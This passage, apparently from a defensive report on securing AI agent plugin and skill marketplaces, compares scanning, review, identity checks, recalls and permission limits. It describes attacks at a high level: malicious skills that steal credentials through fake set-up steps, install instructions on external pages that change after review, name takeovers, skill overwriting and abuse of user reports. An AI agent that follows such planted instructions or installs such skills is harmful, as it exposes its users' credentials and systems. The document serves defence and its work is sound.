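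Checking a public repository can also fail if the released package differs from the repository's code. The same attacker published a package on PyPI from a repository that contained a harmless-looking program. The repository's automated workflow downloaded a different file, which contained the password stealer, and published that through PyPI's trusted-publishing system. The marketplace therefore needs to scan the files users will receive, even when it can verify where they came from.

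Comparing each version with the last makes updates easier to review. New web addresses, commands or set-up instructions deserve more attention than a corrected spelling mistake. The marketplace should also rescan old versions when researchers identify new malware, because a plugin can be dangerous even if it hasn't changed.

Agents could also wait a day before installing routine updates automatically. Defenders found both of the attacker's PyPI packages within two hours, so a day's wait would have protected users there. It would have done little on skills.sh, where the malicious skills stayed up for 22 days. The wait would delay urgent security fixes too, unless users could choose to install them at once.

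### Limiting instructions from other sites

A hash covers the links in a plugin's files but not the pages they lead to. The marketplace can require publishers to include set-up instructions in the package, so that any change to them creates a new version. This would have made AIR's switch visible, but it also means publishers must release an update whenever they change the instructions.

Some plugins, such as one that checks train times, have to read live pages. The agent could use these pages as information but ask the user before following any instruction in them to install or run something. The request should show the page's address, although many users wouldn't know which domain belongs to Google Stitch. A reviewer could check the domain once for everyone before approving the skill.

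Marketplaces can also prevent accidental links to scams by requiring authors to use reserved domains, such as example.com, as placeholders, because nobody can register them. A simple scan could find most placeholders that use other domains.

### Retiring old names

A marketplace should keep the name of a deleted or renamed plugin reserved, so that a stranger can't inherit its links and reputation. GitHub does this for repositories with enough downloads, but Holzbauer and colleagues found seven repositories that were still open to takeover. They recommended that marketplaces distribute their own copies of plugins.

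A marketplace that continues to use GitHub could store each repository's permanent ID number along with its name. If the number changed, the marketplace would stop sending users there until someone investigated. This check wouldn't detect a stolen account, because the repository would keep its number. When an owner openly transfers a plugin, the marketplace could also hold the new owner's first release and tell existing users about the change.

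Skill names also need protection on the user's computer. In Orca's tests, installing a skill silently replaced any other skill with the same name, even one from a different publisher. Orca used this to overwrite a widely used skill maintained by the marketplace's operator. An agent can avoid the problem by including the publisher in each skill's internal name and asking the user before replacing a skill.

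### Asking again when a plugin wants more access

Users should have to approve an update that gives a plugin new powers. Suppose the user approved D, the set of actions that the plugin's author declared, and the new version declares D′. The agent should ask the user again if D′ contains any action that wasn't in D. Chrome similarly disables an updated browser extension that needs significant new permissions until the user accepts them.

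This works only if the agent prevents the plugin from exceeding its declared permissions. Many skills can already use everything their agent can, so an attacker can add a command that steals passwords without declaring any new permission. Red Hat describes a related problem with packaged plugins. A skill can call a command, which runs a script, which contacts an MCP server, but the user agreed only to the original installation.

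Even enforced permissions can't detect every harmful change. An update to an email plugin could misuse its existing permissions to read and send messages without triggering a new consent request. These requests are still valuable for simpler plugins. If an update to a unit converter requests permission to read files, most users have good reason to refuse.

### What users notice and report

User reports are most useful when people can see the problem for themselves. OpenClaw asks ClawHub's users to report suspicious installation instructions, impersonation and requests for credentials that the publisher hasn't declared. Someone who noticed ClawHavoc's fake prerequisite could report it without reading any code.

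User reports, like votes, can only reflect harm that users have noticed. The malicious skills that Zenity's researchers discovered on 1 August had trended during July and were still available. Any earlier reports had not led to their removal.

ClawHub's February rule automatically hid a skill once four different users had reported it. Requiring four reports made hidden harm harder to stop automatically. Suppose again that one user in 10,000 would discover a hidden password theft, and that everyone who discovered it would report it. After 20,000 users, the chance of at least one report would be 86%, but the chance of at least four would be only 14%.

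OpenClaw required users to give a reason with each report, and moderators could act before the fourth. One report with a copy of the malicious command should be enough to start an investigation. Marketplaces can also give security researchers a direct way to report problems. After Unit 42 reported the five malicious skills described earlier, OpenClaw deleted them.

OpenClaw tells users to report vulnerabilities in a skill's own code to its publisher, because ClawHub doesn't maintain that code. This is sensible for honest mistakes, but a deliberate backdoor can look like a mistake, and reporting it to the publisher would warn the attacker. When the publisher's intentions are unclear, the reporter should be able to tell the marketplace privately first.

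### How reports can hide an honest plugin

Under the February rule, any signed-in user could report a skill. OpenClaw described its one-week minimum account age as a condition for publishing, so an attacker could probably have opened accounts and filed reports from them the same day.

Hiding a skill took reports from four different users, and each user could have 20 active reports at a time. Four accounts could therefore hide up to 20 skills, and an attacker needed one more account for every five skills beyond that. With 572 accounts, an attacker could have hidden all 2,857 skills that Koi audited. Moderators would surely have noticed such a large attack, but a competitor who wanted to hide one skill for a weekend would have needed only four accounts.

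Popular plugins can also reach a fixed threshold of reports through honest mistakes. If one user in 5,000 wrongly reports harmless plugins, one with 20,000 users has about a 57% chance of receiving at least four reports, while one with 100 users has almost none. A threshold based on the share of users who report a problem would be fairer to popular plugins, but a single false report could then hide a new plugin with ten users.

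It would be safer to use report counts to decide what moderators review first, and to hide a plugin automatically only when other evidence, such as a scanner warning or a recent change of owner, supports the complaint. OpenClaw can punish people who abuse the reporting system, but the threat does little to deter someone using a disposable free account.

### Holds, appeals and automatic account action

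By November, OpenClaw's moderation page no longer mentioned the four-report threshold or the limit of 20 active reports. It described the holds discussed earlier, which can follow a policy problem or a severe finding.

Publishers can still see information about their own hidden listings. If a scan labels a version malicious, they can download the results, fix the problem and upload a new version. This helps honest publishers correct mistakes, but an attacker can use the same results to learn what to disguise. A marketplace could give full details of ordinary security flaws but less detail about suspected malware, and have a person explain the decision if the publisher appeals.

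A ban also disables the codes that let the publisher's software access ClawHub. Banned publishers can ask for their account back through an appeal form, which matters because a ban may prevent them from signing in to complain. OpenClaw gives no deadline for deciding these appeals, and a slow decision could do almost as much damage as a refusal if the publisher's business depends on a plugin.

Signals that ClawHub considers less certain don't count towards the automatic bans described earlier. This protects honest publishers whose behaviour is merely unusual. However, some hidden attacks may never produce a signal strong enough to count, so staff still need to investigate individual complaints.

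### Why removal leaves installed copies behind

Vercel and Microsoft, which owns GitHub, removed the malicious skills and repositories within 12 hours of hearing from Zenity. This stopped people from getting new copies there. But people who already had the skills needed to delete them by hand, as TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reports.

Copies can also remain public elsewhere. Hoppe found that AIR's test skill was still available on GitHub on 23 September, three months after AIR had revealed what it was. A marketplace that removes a plugin should tell the others, since many list skills from the same repositories.

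### What a recall would need

To recall a plugin, the marketplace has to reach the agents that installed it. ClawHub can't do this from its install records alone, because they leave out some users. The marketplace could instead publish a signed list of malicious versions, which each agent could download and compare with its own plugins. This would be more private, because the marketplace wouldn't need to know what anyone had installed.

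The agent would then disable any matching plugin and tell its user why. It would also have to stop the plugin's hooks and disconnect any MCP servers the plugin had added. Keeping the disabled files for a while would help investigators find out what happened.

A list of hashes would miss a copy that had been changed even slightly. The marketplace could add the attacker's publisher accounts and web addresses to the list, but blocking a whole account would be a mistake if the attacker had stolen it from an honest publisher. In that case, the recall should cover only the versions released after the theft.

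Disabling the plugin also wouldn't recover stolen passwords or remove a program it had already installed. The software in the skills.sh attack looked for credentials in up to 127 places on a Mac or Linux computer. Zenity advises people to treat the computer as compromised if the malicious program ran, and to replace any credentials it could have reached. A recall notice should therefore list the malicious versions and when they were available, so users can tell whether they were affected.

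A false report, a moderator's mistake or a stolen signing key could trigger a recall that disables a legitimate plugin on thousands of computers at once. Requiring two staff members to approve each recall would reduce that risk, and letting users turn the plugin back on after a clear warning would limit the damage from a mistake.

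## Comparing the mechanisms and choosing a combination

No single mechanism deals with all four types of attacker: bulk uploaders, impersonators, publishers who turn a clean plugin malicious, and thieves who take over an established account. The table gives each mechanism's usual result against each type, assuming the operator runs it competently. "Stops" means that most attempts fail.

| Mechanism | Bulk uploader | Impersonator | Clean plugin turned malicious | Account takeover |
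|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account age | Delays: many accounts can age at once | Delays: one old account is enough | Delays: the attacker plans to wait anyway | Misses: the account is already old |
| Identity verification | Delays: each ban costs another identity | Stops, if publishers must prove control of the name | Misses: the publisher has done nothing wrong yet | Misses: the verified owner is genuine |
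| Scanning before listing | Stops copies of malware it recognises | Misses: a faithful copy contains nothing harmful | Misses: the version it scans is clean | Stops familiar malware, if it covers updates |
| Curated review | Stops: reviewers see the repetition | Stops: reviewers can ask the real company | Misses changes outside the package and updates nobody reads | Stops obvious malware, if reviewers read updates |
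| Popularity signals | Delays: new copies start with low counts | Misses: users trust the borrowed name | Misses: real users supply the count | Misses: the count comes with the account |
| Checks after approval | Delays: a removed copy is easy to replace | Stops, once the real owner complains | Stops, if a rescan catches the change | Stops further spread, once someone notices |

A marketplace can also make account theft harder. According to GitHub's *About marketplace badges*, an organisation must require two-factor login from its members to qualify for a publisher badge, so a stolen password alone isn't enough to get into a member's account. GitHub warns that it doesn't inspect the code of apps with the badge.

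### Identity verification or curated review

Identity verification makes publishers accountable for what they upload. It doesn't prevent a malicious upload, but publishers have more reason to behave when their real names are at stake, and banned ones have more trouble coming back. According to Frey's *A new layer of security for certified Android devices* (2025), Google wants to make it harder for attackers to distribute another harmful app quickly after it removes the first. Google began enforcing its verification rule on 30 September 2026 for participating stores in four countries, according to its *Android developer verification* (2026). Two months of enforcement is too short to tell whether repeat attacks have fallen.

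In curated review, reviewers examine the plugin and can reject it. This can prevent the first attack, which identity verification can't. But rejection does little to hinder an attacker who can open a new account for free and submit again.

Verification and review also differ in cost, because the operator pays for verification once per publisher and for review with every release. If verifying a publisher costs $5 and reviewing a release takes $20 of staff time, a publisher with one plugin and nine updates costs $5 to verify and $200 to review. Apple vets both developers and apps. According to *The App Store stopped over $2.2 billion in potentially fraudulent transactions* (2026), it reviewed more than 9.1 million submissions in 2025 and admitted about 306,000 new developers. That is about 30 submissions for each new developer, though many of them came from existing developers or were second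 attempts.

The burden on honest publishers follows the same pattern, since they give up some privacy once for identity checks but wait for review at every release. If the operator wrongly refuses a release, only that release is blocked, and the publisher can often fix it. Apple's *2025 App Store Transparency Report* counts 2.09 million rejected submissions and 387,087 that Apple approved after rejecting them earlier. A wrong ban removes everything a publisher has listed, and identity verification then keeps that person from starting again. Apple received 10,127 appeals and restored 499 developer accounts in 2025. An operator that verifies identities should therefore take more care over appeals against bans than against refusals.

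Review and account checks are each much more effective when the operator uses both. Suppose reviewers catch a share s of malicious submissions, the operator bans the publisher after each catch, and a new account costs the attacker c dollars. If every attempt has the same chance of success, the attacker needs 1/(1 − s) accounts on average to get one plugin listed, which costs c/(1 − s) dollars. The table uses the asking prices given earlier, $2 for an aged GitHub account and $200 for a verified one.

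| | Aged account, $2 | Verified identity, $200 |
|---|---|---|
| No review | $2 | $200 |
| Review catches 80% | $10 | $1,000 |
| Review catches 95% | $40 | $4,000 |

Review gives the operator grounds to ban a contributor, and identity verification makes it harder for that contributor to return under a new account. Attackers learn from each rejected submission, so their later attempts would probably succeed more often than earlier ones.

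Plugins still need later checks even when identity checks and review are used together. In 2025, Apple removed nearly 59,000 apps that had passed review as ordinary games or utilities before their developers changed them to commit financial fraud.

An operator that can use only one mechanism should choose review if the catalogue is small enough for people to read every plugin properly, because one malicious plugin can take everything the agent can access. In a large open registry, where nobody can read every plugin, scanning is a better starting point than identity checks, which would not stop a publisher's first upload from being malicious.

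### Comparing skillsmp with ClawHub

Ideally, a designer would choose between these mechanisms by comparing marketplaces that use different ones. In *Beyond Maliciousness*, Pandey, Singh and colleagues (2026) scanned 6,309 skills from two marketplaces in July and August. A language model read every file in each skill. An agent then ran all but three skills in a sandbox, and a model from another company assessed what happened in most of those runs.

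They measured malicious intent separately from exposure, which is the damage a skill's access could allow, whatever its author intended. They also checked whether authors had accurately listed the tools their skills use.

| | skillsmp | ClawHub |
|---|---|---|
| Skills studied | 3,947 | 2,362 |
| Skills with signs of malicious intent | 6.6% | 3.6% |
| Skills with notable exposure | 39.0% | 65.6% |
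| Skills that list any tools | 9.9% | 17.7% |
| Lists that understate what the skill can do | 31% | 88% |

ClawHub looks safer on intent but worse on exposure and accuracy. Pandey and colleagues acknowledge that the figures can't show whether either marketplace's rules caused these differences.

The researchers chose skills by GitHub stars on skillsmp and by downloads on ClawHub, leaving out the most popular and the least used. The result depended on which skills they sampled. On ClawHub, 6.3% of the first 862 skills showed signs of malice, but the rate fell to 3.6% when the researchers added 1,500 more, so the added skills must have had a rate of only about 2%. With the original sample, the two marketplaces would have had almost the same rate.

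A few prolific authors can also move a marketplace's rate. On skillsmp the average publisher in the sample had 4.1 skills, compared with 1.7 on ClawHub, and one publisher accounted for 266 of the 6,309 skills. Marketplaces also differ in what they list. About half of all the skills scored zero for exposure because they were style guides, reference notes and similar prose, so a marketplace with fewer of those will have higher exposure however well it vets. About a third of the skills with malicious signs were hacking tools that their authors had openly published as such, which one marketplace may allow and another forbid.

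It is also unclear which rules the comparison would test. According to Pandey and colleagues, skillsmp scans skills at installation, while ClawHub documents no mandatory review before publication. OpenClaw's documentation does describe such a review, but ClawHub probably began checking skills before publication only around the end of May. Xiong and Zhang found that 63% of the listings visible in June dated from March and April alone, so many of the ClawHub skills in the sample were probably public before those checks began.

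The labels are uncertain. When the researchers scanned 89 skills again, 84% got the same label. People read 140 of the skills the scanner had cleared and found no missed threats, which suggests it misses few. The researchers haven't yet reported how many of the skills it flagged were threats. Metano Labs, where several of the researchers work, built the scanner.

A marketplace could run a better test by randomly assigning its own new submissions to its ordinary check or a stricter one. Reviewers who don't know the assignments would then examine a sample of the plugins that passed each check. Random assignment would make the two groups similar in publishers, popularity and catalogue.

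### When several checks miss the same plugins

Most marketplaces will use several checks, and how well they work together depends on whether they miss the same malicious plugins. Suppose three checks catch 50%, 60% and 70% of malicious plugins, so they miss 50%, 40% and 30%. If the misses are independent, the share that gets past all three is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.06, or 6%. But if every malicious plugin that gets past the best check also gets past the other two, 30% get through, the same as with the best check alone.

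A more useful way to write the sum is:

share missed by all = P(A misses) × P(B misses, given that A missed) × P(C misses, given that A and B missed)

An operator buying a second scanner needs to know how well it does on the plugins that the first one misses, because its overall catch rate can be misleading.

In practice, the scanners on ClawHub miss many of the same skills. In the audit by Xiong and Zhang, about 35% of the skills that human reviewers flagged got past all three scanners, judging from the published rates. That share would have been 23% if the scanners' misses were independent and 39% if they overlapped completely. Adding the two weaker scanners to the best one therefore raised the share caught from 61% to only about 65%, while raising the share of acceptable skills wrongly flagged from 19% to about 31%. These figures are rough, but a marketplace that treated every flag alike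 would have gained very little from the extra scanners.

Some pairs of mechanisms are especially likely to fail together:

- Account age and popularity both fail when an attacker steals or buys an established account.
- Two language-model scanners may both believe a plausible description, particularly if they use the same model. Koc and colleagues warn that agreement between SkillSpector and ClawHub's final verdict may reflect the fact that both use language models.
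- A scanner and a human reviewer who read the same files on the same day will both miss a web page that changes a week later. The reviewer may also look less carefully after seeing a clean scan result.
- Any set of scanners that attackers can run for themselves will tend to fail together, because an attacker can keep editing a plugin until all of them pass it.

Checks that use different evidence overlap less in what they flag. Pandey and colleagues found that reading a skill's files and running it in a sandbox together flagged 336 skills for malicious intent, but both methods flagged only 11 of them. Some skills included a set-up script that changed the agent's permanent settings, but no other file mentioned the script and the sandbox never ran it, so only reading the files could have revealed it. Conversely, if a skill contacts a new address only in response to a certain request, only running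 it would reveal this. Low overlap doesn't prove that two checks work well together, because some of the flags may be false alarms. Pandey and colleagues say that two of the three threat patterns their sandbox test reports are known to produce false alarms.

### Limiting what plugins can do

Every check so far is meant to recognise a bad plugin or publisher. Permission limits instead reduce what a plugin can do, whether or not anyone has recognised it as malicious. If a calendar plugin can contact only the calendar service and can't open the browser's password files, its publisher gains much less by getting malicious code past the scanner.

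Limits help most when the checks miss the same malicious plugins. Suppose limits prevent 80% of the malicious plugins that get through from doing damage. In the example above, the share that can still do damage falls from 30% to 6% if the checks miss the same plugins, and from 6% to 1.2% if they miss independently.

They also cover a larger problem than malice, which is honest skills with broad access. Among the skills with the highest exposure, Pandey and colleagues found 1,306 with no sign of bad intent and 315 that their scanner considered suspicious or malicious. A review that checks only for hostile authors will approve all 1,306, but an honest skill with broad access is still dangerous if someone takes over its publisher's account or hides instructions in a document it reads.

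The skill format offers little help, because the optional list of tools in a skill's header works as advance permission. At least one major agent runs the listed tools without asking the user and leaves every other tool available. Of the 770 skills in the study that had such a list, 304 listed at least one kind of access they didn't appear to need, which an agent that works this way would allow without confirmation.

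A marketplace can work out a skill's likely access from its files instead of relying on the author. Pandey and colleagues suggest looking for dangerous combinations of access. In their sample, 397 skills could both read credentials and send data over the network. By another count, 628 could read private data, take in untrusted content and send information out, which together let an attacker extract the data. Those groups are small enough for people to review. The agent could also refuse such combinations by default and let the user approve a particular destination.

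One good objection to relying on limits is that they can make plugins less useful. Li and colleagues point to ChatGPT's original plugins, which OpenAI introduced in 2023. These ran on the developer's own servers, could perform only the operations they declared, and went through mandatory review. OpenAI closed the system in April 2024 after few developers or users had adopted it, partly because of the restrictions and partly because many plugin authors found it too hard to write a formal interface description.

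Limits also can't stop a plugin from misusing access it needs or persuading its user to act outside the agent. An email plugin, for example, has to be able to send email, so limits can't remove that access. A sandbox around the agent wouldn't have protected ClawHavoc's victims on Macs if they pasted the command into their own terminal. Limits can therefore add to vetting but not replace it. The marketplace also depends on the agent's developers to enforce them.

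### A volunteer registry with 300 submissions a day

A hypothetical free registry receives 300 submissions a day, including updates, or 2,100 a week. It has 16 volunteers who each give five hours a week, and a scanning budget of $500 a month. At 30 minutes per submission, reviewing everything would take 1,050 hours a week. The volunteers have 80 hours, enough for 160 reviews.

The load is high even by the standards of a large project. WordPress' *Update on the status of the team* (2026) reports a record of around 700 submissions a week in May for its plugin directory. The registry in this example should start with measures whose cost barely grows with the number of submissions:

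1. Set up a way to report plugins, remove everything from one publisher and tell agents which versions are malicious. Something bad will get through early on.
2. Limit new publishers to two listings until they have a clean record, require accounts to be a week old, and reject any name prefix that doesn't match the publisher.
3. Hold every release until a scan finishes. At the prices Yang and colleagues paid for a cheap model, scanning each of 9,000 monthly submissions three times would cost about $127.
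4. Block exact matches with known malware automatically, and send other serious warnings to the volunteers.
5. Offer domain verification to publishers who want to prove a company name. Volunteers shouldn't collect passports, which they would then have to protect.

The scanner from the earlier example, which catches 80% of malicious plugins and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones, would send the volunteers about 107 flagged submissions in a normal week. After checking those, they would have time for 53 more reviews. They could use 25 for a random sample of plugins that passed the scan and 28 for user reports and fast-growing plugins.

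In an attack on ClawHavoc's scale, the scanner would flag about 292 submissions a week, far more than the volunteers could review. The registry should keep releases from new publishers on hold until the volunteers catch up, and it should have former reviewers it can call on. WordPress's queue reached about 1,050 plugins in mid-April and fell to zero within a few weeks of new reviewers joining.

Other projects with small review teams have also adopted automated review. Obsidian, a note-taking program with more than 4,000 plugins and themes, launched automated reviews in May 2026, according to kepano's *The future of Obsidian plugins* (2026). Until then, its team reviewed only a plugin's first submission. The new system scans every version and worked through more than 2,300 waiting submissions within days, according to NeuronFeed's *Obsidian launches AI powered plugin review system after 120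 million downloads*. People still review plugins that are popular, featured or flagged by users. Since June, WordPress has held every plugin update for a waiting period while several AI models and a scanner examine the changes, according to its *Automated Security Review*. WordPress blocks updates with a high risk score.

The registry should decide in advance what would count as failure. The thresholds below are suggestions.

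| Measure | Sign of failure |
|---|---|
| Malicious plugins in the random sample | Any in 12 weeks |
| Who first finds each malicious plugin | Outsiders find more than the registry does |
| Installs between a malicious release and its removal | The total rises from one quarter to the next |
| Age of the oldest flagged submission nobody has read | More than a week |
| Warnings that volunteers overturn | So many that they start approving without reading |

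The sample would reach 300 plugins in 12 weeks. At the lower estimate of prevalence, the scanner should miss fewer than one malicious plugin a week. Finding one in that sample would suggest that it misses about seven a week. A single discovery could be due to chance, so the registry should check a larger sample before it changes the scanner.

Queue figures can also mislead. WordPress' *Plugins Team* (2026) listed 4,770 plugins in its queue in early May, but only 478 that reviewers had not yet processed or answered. Most of the others were presumably waiting for their developers to make changes. Reporting only the larger number would make the reviewers' backlog look about ten times its actual size.

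### A company directory with 20 submissions a day

A company that runs the official directory for its own agent might receive 20 submissions each working day, including updates. If it employs four reviewers who can each review for six hours a day, it has 24 hours of review time a day.

Reading each of the 20 submissions once, for 30 minutes, would take ten hours, but many plugins need several rounds. WordPress' *Stats of Plugins Team after WordCamp US* (2025) gives an average of 6.19 review cycles for each approval. If every later round took ten minutes, the 20 submissions would need about 27 hours, more than the company has. If publishers could find the simple errors themselves and bring the average down to three rounds, the work would take about 17 hours, leaving reviewers seven hours a day to retest approved plugins.

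This company can afford strict checks from the start, so its order is different:

1. Verify every publisher's legal identity and control of the name on the listing. Starting later would leave a group of older publishers whom the company couldn't reliably ban.
2. Give publishers the automated checks to run before they submit.
3. Have a person review every new plugin and every update, with a comparison to the previous version and a test run that uses fake credentials.
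4. Distribute stored copies of the approved files, and recheck the pages they link to every day.
5. Give each plugin only the access that its reviewer approved, and have the agent enforce it.

A small registry that checks publishers' legal identities has little use for an account-age rule, because a legal identity is harder to replace than an old account. It can also leave popularity out of its ranking at first, since its catalogue is small enough for staff to judge the plugins by testing them.

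An unannounced test would be the most useful measure of failure. A separate team could submit five disguised malicious plugins a month, or 60 a year, under genuine-looking company names. If reviewers approved any, the team would withdraw them before users could install them. Even if reviewers caught all 60, they could still be missing up to about 5% of similar attacks, at 95% confidence. If they missed several of the same kind, the company would know what to change. The test plugins have to be as varied as real attacks, or reviewers will learn to recognise the testers' style.

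The company should also count approved plugins that later turn malicious, banned publishers who return under another name, and refusals that a second reviewer reverses. A rise in reversals would mean that reviewers were wrongly refusing more honest publishers. The company should separately track how often it refuses plugins that compete with its own products, because security figures alone wouldn't show bias against competitors.
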